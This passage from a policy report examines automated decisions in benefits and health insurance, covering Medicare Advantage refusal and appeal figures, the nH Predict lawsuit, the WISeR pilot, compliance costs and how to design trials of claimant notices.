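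The French reform also leaves open whether an agency can treat silence as agreement. Claimants still have to submit the declaration, and the payment stops if they don't. Self-employed people have to enter their own earnings, as before. For people whose only income is wages, an agency could go further and treat the pre-filled figure as final unless they object, as long as the payment continues and they can correct the figure later without a penalty.

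Medicaid's renewal rules come close to this. A state may use its data to keep somebody covered without asking, but if the data suggest that the person no longer qualifies, it has to contact them before ending coverage. By KFF's count, about six in ten people who kept coverage in the recheck did so without filling in a form. This saves claimants work and leaves staff with fewer people to chase. Most people who lose coverage can still return the form within 90 days without making a new application.

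### Reminders and help

Trials of letters and calls show that agencies can sometimes raise reply rates. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) worked with the US tax authority to write again to 35,050 people in California who seemed eligible for a tax credit and had not responded to a first notice. Of those sent a second letter much like the first, 14% claimed the credit, compared with 23% of those sent a simpler version. People who don't answer one letter may answer the next, and some fail to reply because the letter is badly written, not because they are indifferent.

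Elizabeth Linos and colleagues (2022) later ran six experiments on the same tax credit with about a million people, and none of their messages made a detectable difference. The people in the first trial had already filed a tax return and only had to send back a worksheet, while many in the later experiments would have had to file a return first. Reminders seem to work when people have little left to do.

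Offering people help with an application can get some to enroll who wouldn't after a letter alone. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably entitled to food assistance but weren't getting it. Over nine months, 6% of those who weren't contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got a letter and a reminder postcard, and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application by phone.

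Timing also matters. Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville (2021) studied San Francisco's food assistance programme, which assigned renewal interviews to dates roughly at random. People whose interviews fell late in the month, close to the deadline, were about a fifth less likely to renew than those with early interviews, because they had less time to reschedule or find missing documents. An agency can give people more time by scheduling interviews earlier, without sending any extra letters.

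In all four studies, people stood to gain or keep a benefit. People whom an agency suspects of owing money may be more afraid of its letters, so a debt team should run its own trial before relying on these figures. It could randomly vary the second contact, for example by sending half of the people a letter and phoning the other half.

### Queues that can't refuse

Some people won't answer even good reminders, so the agency needs a rule for them. One option is Nowak's rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may queue a household but never reject it. The rule is cautious because such software misses many eligible people. In Togo, a programme that ranked households by mobile-phone data failed to reach 53% of the eligible households in its rural evaluation.

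Nowak has so far tested the queue only on an invented population. Another weakness is that when there is money for only 10,000 households, the one in place 40,000 has in effect been refused, even though neither the software nor a person rejected it. A benefits agency that adopts the rule therefore needs a time limit for each case in the queue and someone responsible for the oldest cases.

The rule is easier to apply to debts and renewals, because the claimant is already receiving the money. The software can flag a mismatch, but there is no debt until a caseworker finds evidence of one, and nothing happens to the claimant before then. Michigan's ban on fraud findings from mismatches alone follows the same principle. Requiring a caseworker's review doesn't guarantee a careful one, and a reviewer who can only apply the software's rules will mostly repeat its mistakes.

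### A checklist for the procedure

1. Who has to prove what? The agency should be able to show when the person earned the money before it calls anything a debt. To test this, take ten cases where nobody replied, set aside the silence, and see whether the rest of the file would support the decision.
2. Does the agency use the data it holds first? It should check payroll records for the exact period and ask employers for anything missing. It should also search for a newer address, and treat returned post as a sign that it hasn't asked yet.
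3. Does a person look at silent cases? The reviewer needs the power to close a case without a manager's approval, and enough time to phone the claimant. The agency should also publish how many errors its random checks of silent cases turn up.
4. Does payment continue meanwhile? It should continue until someone has made a decision on evidence. If the claimant turns out to have been overpaid during the check, the agency should recover that part slowly and without a penalty, since the delay was its own.

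## Appeals after an automated refusal

Even an agency that follows every item on that checklist will make some wrong decisions, and many agencies and insurers never ask people before deciding. The affected person can then only appeal, and by that time the harm has begun. The payment has stopped, or the patient is in a hospital bed waiting for a place that her insurer won't fund. The institution also has less reason to hurry. An agency that asks for payslips before it decides needs an answer to close the case, but an insurer that has already refused can wait for the patient or her doctor to appeal, and most of them never do.

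### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the public health insurance that covers most Americans over 65. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all of these plans require *prior authorisation* for some services, so the doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treating the patient. Insurers increasingly use software to review these requests, but the published figures don't separate refusals that began with software from the rest.

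KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest yearly counts. The numbers of appeals below are calculated from its percentages and rounded.

| Stage, 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
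| Reversed in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |
| Refused and never appealed | About 3.6 million | 88.5% of refusals |

The *reversal rate* is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes in the person's favour, here 80.7%. A reversal may mean the insurer made a mistake or the doctor later sent a document missing from the first request. KFF notes that in either case the patient may have waited for care the insurer eventually approved.

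Refusal rates can mislead too, because insurers decide different numbers of requests per member. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but UnitedHealth decided 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members.

For 2025, insurers had to post percentages on their websites but could leave out the counts behind them, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have had no appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures from the largest companies. Six Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests on average and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The rise in refusals from an earlier 7.7% is probably smaller than it looks, because KFF weighted the 2025 figures by membership, which gives more influence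 to insurers like UnitedHealth that get few requests and refuse many of them.

The reversal rate was lower in Medicaid plans run by private insurers (47%) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%) than in Medicare Advantage. Different rules on outside review may explain part of the gap. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating can fall if the reviewer overturns the refusal. The other two markets have no automatic outside review. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that some Medicare Advantage insurers may therefore prefer to reverse refusals before they reach the reviewer. A high reversal rate can reflect this preference as well as bad first decisions.

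### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

In an invented example, an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80. The 80% reversal rate may not hold for all 1,000 refusals, because nobody has reviewed the 900 that patients didn't appeal. If the appeal reviewer judged all 100 appeals correctly, the total number of wrong refusals is 80 plus however many of those 900 were wrong.

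| Wrong refusals among the 900 that nobody appealed | Wrong refusals in total |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| 10% | 170 |
| 50% | 530 |
| All | 980 |

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused. Someone whose refusal is obviously wrong has more reason to appeal, which would make the unappealed refusals more accurate than the appealed ones. But a frail patient with no relatives to help may not appeal even an obvious mistake. Appeal figures can't show which effect is stronger.

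The same arithmetic puts the number of wrong Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024 between 380,000 and about 4 million. An insurer could also use the counts to make itself look good by pointing out that appeals changed fewer than 1% of the 52.8 million decisions, but that would treat everyone who didn't appeal as having agreed with the result.

In answers to Parliament in 2023, the British government said that claimants had appealed about 8% of initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and that tribunals had overturned about 4%. Claimants who reach a hearing win about two-thirds of the time. Neither the 4% nor the two-thirds is the share of initial decisions that were wrong. Reading the 4% that way assumes that everyone who gave up had received a correct decision, and the two-thirds covers only people who kept going.

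Caseworkers make these decisions from a health professional's assessment, so the comparison with insurance is about appeals, not automation. Before going to the tribunal, which is independent, a claimant must ask the department to look again, normally within a month. A Medicare Advantage insurer reviews its own refusal at the first stage of appeal. The department has already had a chance to correct the plainest mistakes by the time a case reaches the tribunal, so a two-thirds success rate there is worrying in a different way from an insurer's 80%.

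An institution can narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the invented example, suppose an independent reviewer checks 200 of the 900 and finds 30 wrong, or 15%. That suggests about 135 wrong refusals among the 900, and about 215 in total. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 170 and 260, compared with the original range of 80 to 980. The reviewer should be free to phone the patient's doctor, because otherwise a document missing from the file will lead to the same mistake again.

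For a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general similarly had reviewers examine a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals, which 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, so the appeal figures alone were consistent with any error rate from about 6% to almost 99%. The error rate can be much higher, as in Michigan, which reversed about 70% of its unappealed fraud findings when it reviewed them.

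### Nursing facilities and the nH Predict lawsuit

Refusals especially harm people leaving hospital who still need nursing or rehabilitation. KFF reports that the first refusal delayed this care by five to six days on average. Many members also pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. The table combines the inspector general's figures with the calculation above. Its last two columns give the smallest and largest share of refusals that could have been wrong, assuming every appeal was decided correctly.

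| Care after hospital | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals reversed | Wrong, at least | Wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals have shown a similar share of all refusals to be wrong for nursing facilities and long-term care hospitals, although they overturned 95% of appealed refusals for nursing facilities and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Given the 95% figure, we can't be confident in the nursing facility refusals that nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers nursing facilities in June 2024, raises the same concern. It also found that insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests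 from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else.

One contractor, naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of the nursing facility requests. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that handled requests themselves refused 11%. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them.

NaviHealth also makes nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with earlier patients. In November 2023 the families of two UnitedHealth members who had died sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that the program has a 90% error rate, because patients win more than 90% of appeals, and that the company counted on few members appealing,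 about 0.2%. UnitedHealth denies this and says that the program is a guide for staff and families and doesn't make coverage decisions.

If both of the families' figures are right, 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but only 0.2% of refusals were appealed. Those appeals would show that 0.18% of all refusals were wrong. The 99.8% that weren't appealed would remain unexamined, so the true error rate could be very high, but these figures can't establish it.

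In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and excused the families from completing Medicare's appeal process first. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. The inspector general's figures don't show this either, because they concern admission to a nursing facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending payment for patients already there.

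### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, run directly by the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI and other software to review requests for more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators.

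Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor's office sends a request, and the contractor checks it against Medicare's coverage rules, normally within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. A clinician must confirm that a request fails the rules before the contractor refuses it. The contractor then writes to the doctor's office and sends the patient a copy. A doctor can treat the patient without sending a request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

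The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail and tell the doctor that she can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS's list of required contents doesn't include a statement that software took part, so a patient could read the letter without learning that it did. If the contractor dismisses a request because of a missing number or a wrong form, nobody reviews the medical need, and the guide's rules on dismissals don't mention a copy for the patient.

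The patient can't formally appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment and billed Medicare, and Medicare has denied the claim. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor must first give the patient a standard notice that Medicare may not pay. The patient can then choose to get the treatment with Medicare billed, get it without billing Medicare, or go without it. Only a patient who picks the first option can appeal, and the provider may ask her to pay up front. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore has to depend on her doctor to resubmit the request.

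The contractors earn a percentage of the spending they avert. CMS withholds or takes back the payment for a denial if the patient wins an appeal, but a contractor faces no such loss when a wrongly refused patient gives up. CMS also audits decisions for accuracy. Low quality scores cut a contractor's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

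Official figures are still incomplete. The same records show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites *Washington Post* figures for Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. That review changed more than half of the initial negative results. If it was the required check before a refusal, the patients may have heard nothing about it. Otherwise, they may have waited through a refusal and a second request. None of these figures is a reversal rate for appeals. In June 2026 Rep. DelBene's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress asking CMS for refusal and appeal rates in each state.

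Some patients didn't get a decision letter. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, the contractor had sent no letters to doctors or patients. In Washington, doctors complained of blank or incomplete letters. The New Jersey contractor said it had fixed most causes of its backlog, and the Arizona contractor said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. The warnings don't show how many patients lost care they needed.

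Ohio's contractor handled its unfinished software better. A month before the launch, it told CMS that it would approve every request until its system worked. Patients there still reported long waits through their doctors, but default approvals don't require anyone to appeal.

Appeal figures will miss other effects. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection in his spine. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that when he went in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He returned about a month later for the injection. His clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If he stops getting the injections, there will be no refusal to appeal.

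A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett suggests that many people may be getting less care. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the six states over the first half of 2026, relative to the trend elsewhere, and that other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Reviewing a sample of refused and abandoned requests would help answer that, as it would for the insurers.

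### What a working appeal needs

The refusal has to give a reason that the person can answer. If it says only "Not medically necessary", the patient has to guess what was missing. If it says "We refused the injection because your notes don't show six weeks of physiotherapy", she knows what to send if she had the physiotherapy at another clinic. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that insurers have had to give specific reasons since January 2026. The refusal should also give the real reason. If software flagged the request because the expected stay was too long, a patient whose letter mentions only the coverage rules won't know that the length of stay is in dispute.

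The reviewer needs the authority to change the result, as some of the laws described earlier require, and should be neither the person who made the refusal nor someone who reports to them. The reviewer should see the software's output alongside the patient's new evidence and be able to decide against the rule in an unusual case. It also helps if lost appeals go automatically to an independent reviewer, as they do in Medicare Advantage.

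The deadline for an appeal has to suit someone who is ill or has just lost income. When a Medicare Advantage insurer plans to stop paying for a nursing facility, the patient gets at least two days' notice and must ask for a fast outside review by noon on the day before payment ends. Someone recovering from a stroke can easily miss that deadline. A better rule would let the facility or a relative start the review with one phone call, and would continue payment until the reviewer decides.

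Finally, a reversal should help people who never appealed. Suppose 50 of the 80 reversals in the invented example happened because the software couldn't read physiotherapy notes from outside clinics. The insurer should record that cause, fix the software, and search the 900 unappealed refusals for the same problem. It should reopen any affected cases without waiting for the patients to write. During Robodebt, Australia's welfare department instead kept averaging incomes while tribunals ruled against it case by case. In January 2018, after a court struck down a rule that limited Personal Independence Payment for people with psychological distress, the British government said it would check about 1.6 million claims without requiring claimants to apply.

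## What asking costs and how to measure whether it works

Searching 900 old refusals for a repeated mistake takes staff time, and so does almost everything else that would give patients and claimants a better chance to be heard. The formula for deciding when to ask combines all of this into one figure, c, the cost of asking one person, but the value used for c, 25, was invented. To get a real figure, an agency has to add up its own spending, the time it takes from the people it asks, and the extra work it creates for professionals.

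### Costs to the organisation

The first expense is an inventory of every program that affects decisions about people, the data it uses and the staff who act on its output. Without it, an agency may not recognize that a routine that divides a yearly income by 26 is an automated system. The inventory costs the same whether the agency writes to 100 people or 100,000, and so does drafting, testing and translating the letter. The cost of postage, phone staff and reviewers who reopen files rises with the number of people asked. To know whether the letters work, the agency also has to record what it sent, what came back and what changed as a result.

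California has published one of the more detailed official estimates of such costs, for the automated-decision rules that apply to businesses from January 2027. The state's privacy agency commissioned it from a consulting firm. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) assumed that a business would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days to comply. At a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would cover, so they averaged the totals for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, which gave $835 million. For later years they assumed 15% to 30% of that.

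The consultants estimated the hours using their own judgment, guided by what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. They left out work they thought existing law already required. They also priced every hour at a programmer's rate, although lawyers would write much of a notice and clerks would answer calls about it.

The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the method. Its exceptions concerned forecasts for the whole state economy, not the hours or the number of businesses. Genest and Williams (2024) were much more critical in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a review they wrote as consultants at the request of the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the rules. They objected that the estimate covered programming an opt-out page but not the staff who would handle the requests, run a separate human process for each automated decision,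 and answer people's questions. They did not estimate these costs. Their objection still seems right, whatever their client's interest, because handling replies and human review make up most of the cost of asking once the system is running.

The California Privacy Protection Agency later narrowed its rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* then estimated that 10% of businesses would have to comply, based on the agency's own knowledge of how businesses use the technology.

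| | First version, 2024 | Final version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | 13,082 to 52,326 (average about 30,500) | 5,233 |
| Cost of the automated-decision rules | $835 million in year one, then $125–250 million a year | $448 million over ten years |
| Ten-year cost per business (calculated from the rows above) | About $64,000 to $101,000 | About $86,000 |

The total fell mainly because the agency expected far fewer businesses to be covered. The estimated cost for each business that still has to comply probably changed little. If the true share were 20% instead of 10%, the total would double.

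The narrowing also shifted some work to the people affected. The draft would have made businesses tell people, within 15 days of an adverse decision, that they could ask how the technology was used. The agency dropped this requirement to reduce the number of notices, so people now have to remember the notice they got beforehand. Businesses may also cover several systems in one notice, which saves money and gives people less to read, provided that the notice stays specific.

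The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates $282 billion in benefits over ten years and $4.8 billion in costs for the whole package of rules. The benefits are avoided cybercrime losses, which the agency attributes only to its rules on security audits and risk assessments, so they can't show whether notices about automated decisions are worth sending. Genest and Williams found that the first version of the estimate averaged past growth in cybercrime without allowing for compounding, then compounded the result. Correcting this cut the projected losses for 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. The business group CalChamber called the analysis behind the approved rules "paper-thin".

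The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* estimates that the EU's AI Act would bring one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk application, recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000, and costs of €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The Commission's review board gave an early draft a negative opinion. A support study for the Commission had arrived at a higher figure of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory news service. That figure includes the costs of human oversight and providing information.

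The public argument was mostly about two assumptions. The first was that a firm would have to set up a quality-management system from scratch. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the support study, replied that this misstated its numbers. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the system and €71,400 a year to maintain it, and only firms without one would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it misleading to count the system at all, because most companies making AI already had one. The second assumption was that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted this because of the Act's broad definition and asked for a substitute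 assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022).

These figures are of little use to a hospital or benefits agency because they mainly cover costs to companies that build AI systems. They are also based on the 2021 draft, before legislators added the duty to inform affected people and those people's right to an explanation.

Colorado has no official estimate of what its new law will cost the organisations that use automated systems. In *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) estimate that it will cost the state $56,286, nearly all of it for a lawyer to write the rules. They assume that state agencies can comply within existing budgets, although the law covers public benefits and requires notices, human review and three years of records. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*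 page, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft rules' publication, but the page carried no such analysis in September 2026. Australia's rule should cost less to follow, since an organisation edits one privacy policy instead of writing to people, but the organisation still needs the inventory.

### Costs to the affected person

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden people face when they deal with a government programme. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out what the programme offers and what it requires of them. *Compliance costs* are the forms, documents, waiting, travel and fees. *Psychological costs* include stress, stigma and the loss of control over their own affairs. The claimant with the disputed income faces all three. He has to work out what the letter means and find his old payslips,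 and he may worry about an accusation of fraud until the agency replies.

Agencies can see what they spend on letters, but usually not how much work people do to answer them. Michael Anne Kyle and Austin Frakt (2021), in *Patient Administrative Burden in the US Health Care System*, used a survey of about 4,200 insured adults under 65. In the previous year, 73% had done at least one administrative task for their care, such as dealing with a bill or an insurer's approval, and 24% had delayed care or gone without it because of such tasks. People with disabilities were the most likely to report doing these tasks. The 24% is too high to ignore, though it may be somewhat off because it relies on people's own accounts of why they delayed or missed care.

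In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li directly measured the benefits lost when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits. The number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16% and stayed down. Applications fell by only 10%, so the closures must have discouraged many people who would have qualified. The losses were largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

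Longer queues at the neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the extra travel. A benefits agency that sends 50,000 letters without hiring anyone to answer the phone would create a similar queue, and the people who most need to talk to someone would be stuck in it.

Stress is harder to measure. *First, Do No Harm* (Ben Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared 149 English local authorities while the government reassessed about a million people on its main out-of-work disability benefit. For every 10,000 people reassessed, areas saw about 6 additional suicides and 2,700 additional reports of mental health problems, with the largest increases in the most deprived places. Because the study compared areas, it can't prove that the people who suffered were the ones reassessed. Reassessment is also a much heavier demand than a letter about payslips. Still, the findings are a reason for agencies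 to consider possible harm to recipients, as well as their own postage costs, when they ask for proof.

To include these costs in c, an agency can ask people at the end of a call how long it took them to find what they needed, and value that time at an ordinary wage. At an invented wage of 15 an hour, three hours comes to 45, which is more than the whole 25 in the formula. Most of that work is done only by people who respond, so at a reply rate of 0.4 the average is about 18 for each person asked. The agency should look separately at people who take far longer than average, since they may be the ones who give up.

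### Costs to professionals

A notice that tells a patient to talk to her doctor makes work for the doctor. Notified patients in NOTIFY-1 had more heart tests than patients who weren't notified, though the Boston alerts didn't have that effect. A hospital should still reserve clinic time before it sends the first batch of notices.

Patients also send more messages. Bryan Steitz and colleagues reported in 2021 that when Vanderbilt University Medical Center began releasing test results to patients immediately, the share of results that patients saw before their clinician rose from about 10% to about 40%, and messages from patients who had just read a result roughly doubled. They couldn't tell how many of those messages a better explanation would have prevented, but a hospital can find out by having nurses note what each patient wanted to know.

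Clinicians who get many alerts also give less attention to each one. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied electronic reminders to 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and fell further when reminders were repeated. A new alert can therefore make doctors more likely to ignore the alerts they already get, an effect that the new alert's own trial may miss. A hospital that adds a calcium alert should check whether responses to its kidney and drug-interaction alerts drop.

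### Cost per changed outcome

A changed outcome is a result that happened because the institution asked, such as a withdrawn debt or a recorded decision about a statin, whichever way the patient decides. The institution has to subtract results that would have happened anyway, such as the few statin prescriptions in NOTIFY-1's usual-care group.

Suppose a hospital's software flags 1,000 old scans (all prices and rates here are invented). A human check of the scan and chart costs 20 per flag, a notice costs 5, and handling a reply costs 30. Half of the notified patients reply, so the notice and any reply cost an average of 20 per patient notified. Of every 100 patients notified, 25 make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made.

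| Flags that survive the checks | Patients notified | Cost of checks | Cost of notices and replies | Changed outcomes | Cost per changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 20,000 | 16,000 | 200 | 180 |
| 40% | 400 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 10% | 100 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 25 | 880 |

The hospital pays for 1,000 checks in every row, so each useful result costs more when the software raises more false alarms. The middle row is close to NOTIFY-1, where about 41% of flags remained, although most of the others were removed because of chart exclusions, not because they were false alarms.

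Skipping the checks saves the hospital money, but the harm from unnecessary letters can outweigh the saving. In the middle row, writing to all 1,000 patients would cost 20,000 and produce the same 100 useful decisions, at 200 each, and 600 people would get a letter they should never have received. The hospital would save 8,000, or about 13 for each of those 600 people. If one in five of them books a needless appointment that costs 100, the average harm is 20 per person, which is more than the saving even without counting the worry.

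The 280 figure also leaves out costs that other people bear. If each of the 100 changed outcomes involves a visit that costs 100, and each of the 200 people who reply spends an hour valued at 20, the total rises from 28,000 to 42,000, or 420 per changed outcome. A hospital could report 280 and a patient group 420 for the same programme, and both could be right because they count different costs.

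False alarms have the opposite effect with the disputed debts, because the letters are meant to find the agency's mistakes. In the earlier example, 40% of people reply, and a reply corrects a wrong debt 70% of the time. If 8% of debts are wrong, every 100 letters correct about 2.2 of them, at a cost of about 1,120 per correction. If 2% are wrong, each correction costs about 4,460, which is more than the 4,000 that a wrong debt was assumed to cost the claimant. As an agency improves its software, each correction therefore costs more, and the agency may eventually have good reason to send fewer letters.

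### What to count

Reply rate is the easiest result to measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose an agency replaces its form with a text message that shows a yearly income and a button marked "Correct". For every 100 people, replies rise from 40 to 70, but corrections fall from 3 to 1 because people confirm a figure that is accurate but irrelevant to the agency's decision. A manager who looked only at replies would wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

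| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Reply rate | Replies in time, divided by everyone asked, including people whose letters came back |
| Corrections per 100 asked | Decisions that changed because of evidence in a reply |
| Mistaken corrections per 100 asked | Full checks on a random sample of the changed decisions |
| Errors among people who didn't reply | Full checks on a random sample of unanswered cases |
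| Outcome after six months | Whether the debt stands, the benefit is still being paid, or the patient has made a decision |
| Cost per person asked | Staff minutes, postage and extra visits, plus the person's own time |

The agency can't substitute a drop in appeals for these measures, because people may have stopped appealing out of fatigue. The reversal rate has the same problem, since it covers only decisions that people appealed.

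The agency should split every measure by language, age, disability and internet access. An overall reply rate of 40% could mean 45% among the four in five people who have internet at home and 20% among the rest. The agency needs to know each person's group before it writes to them, because asking about disability on the reply form, for example, would miss disabled people who never reply. Records of interpreter requests, large-print letters and past contact by phone can help, and a random sample of non-repliers can fill some gaps. This information is sensitive, so the team that decides the cases shouldn't see it unless it needs it to contact the person.

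### Randomising who is asked

Comparing the number of corrections before and after an agency starts writing to people can mislead, because the software, the caseload or the economy may change at the same time. A randomised trial avoids this problem. The agency or hospital can use the two-by-two design suggested earlier for calcium notices, in which the message goes to no one, only the professional, only the affected person, or both. It then measures the same outcome in every arm, including for people who never reply. Reviewers who judge whether a decision was corrected shouldn't know which arm it came from.

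Where the law requires a notice, the agency can't withhold it from a comparison group, but it can randomise what the law leaves open, such as the form of the second contact. If it doesn't have enough staff to start everywhere at once, it can introduce the new process office by office in a random order and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting.

The size of the trial depends on how small a difference it has to detect. Suppose that the usual process corrects 5% of decisions and the agency hopes that asking will raise this to 8%. For two equal arms, the number of people needed in each is

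n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is called 80% power. The part in square brackets, 0.1211, reflects how much the results vary by chance. So n is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1211 / 0.0009, or about 1,055 people per arm and 4,220 for all four.

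Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. To detect a rise from 5% to 6%, the agency would need about 8,150 people per arm. If the professional's message alone achieves 8% and messaging both achieves 9%, showing that the extra message helps would take about 12,200 per arm. This is probably one reason nobody has yet shown whether the patient's copy of a calcium notice adds anything.

Two complications further increase the number of people a trial needs. A doctor who gets alerts about some patients may start looking for calcium in the others, so a hospital should usually assign whole practices, not individual patients, to an arm. Patients of the same practice tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With 20 patients per practice and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial needs 38% more people, or about 1,460 per arm. The second complication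 is measuring results separately for each group. If one claimant in ten needs an interpreter, an arm of 1,055 will include only about 105 such people, too few to show whether the letter helped them. The agency can invite more of them into the trial, or rely mainly on calls and interviews to learn about them.

### Signs of failure

Someone outside the team that sends the letters should review the figures every month and be able to pause collections or notices. The table lists the warning signs.

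| Sign | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody objects | The form has no room for an objection, or people fear losing their benefit | Send test objections through every channel and see whether a reviewer gets them; add a box and say that objecting won't affect payment |
| Replies never change a decision | Reviewers lack authority or time, or the question doesn't matter | Let reviewers close cases themselves; if no answer could matter, send a notice without a question |
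| Silence is concentrated in one group | Wrong language, old addresses, online-only replies | Phone people in their own language, and take no action on unanswered cases in that group until somebody has reached them |
| Most people confirm the record, but random checks find errors | The form shows a true figure that doesn't settle the case | Ask for the missing fact, such as the dates of work |
| Many callers ask what the letter means | The finding or the next step is unclear | Rewrite the letter and test it on readers before sending more |
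| Clinicians stop opening alerts | Too many alerts, or no clear action | Remove the alerts that lead to nothing, and combine the rest |

A low reply rate in a small group may be luck. If the usual rate is 40% and only 2 of 10 Vietnamese speakers reply, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in six. If only 10 of 50 reply, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the agency should start phoning them.
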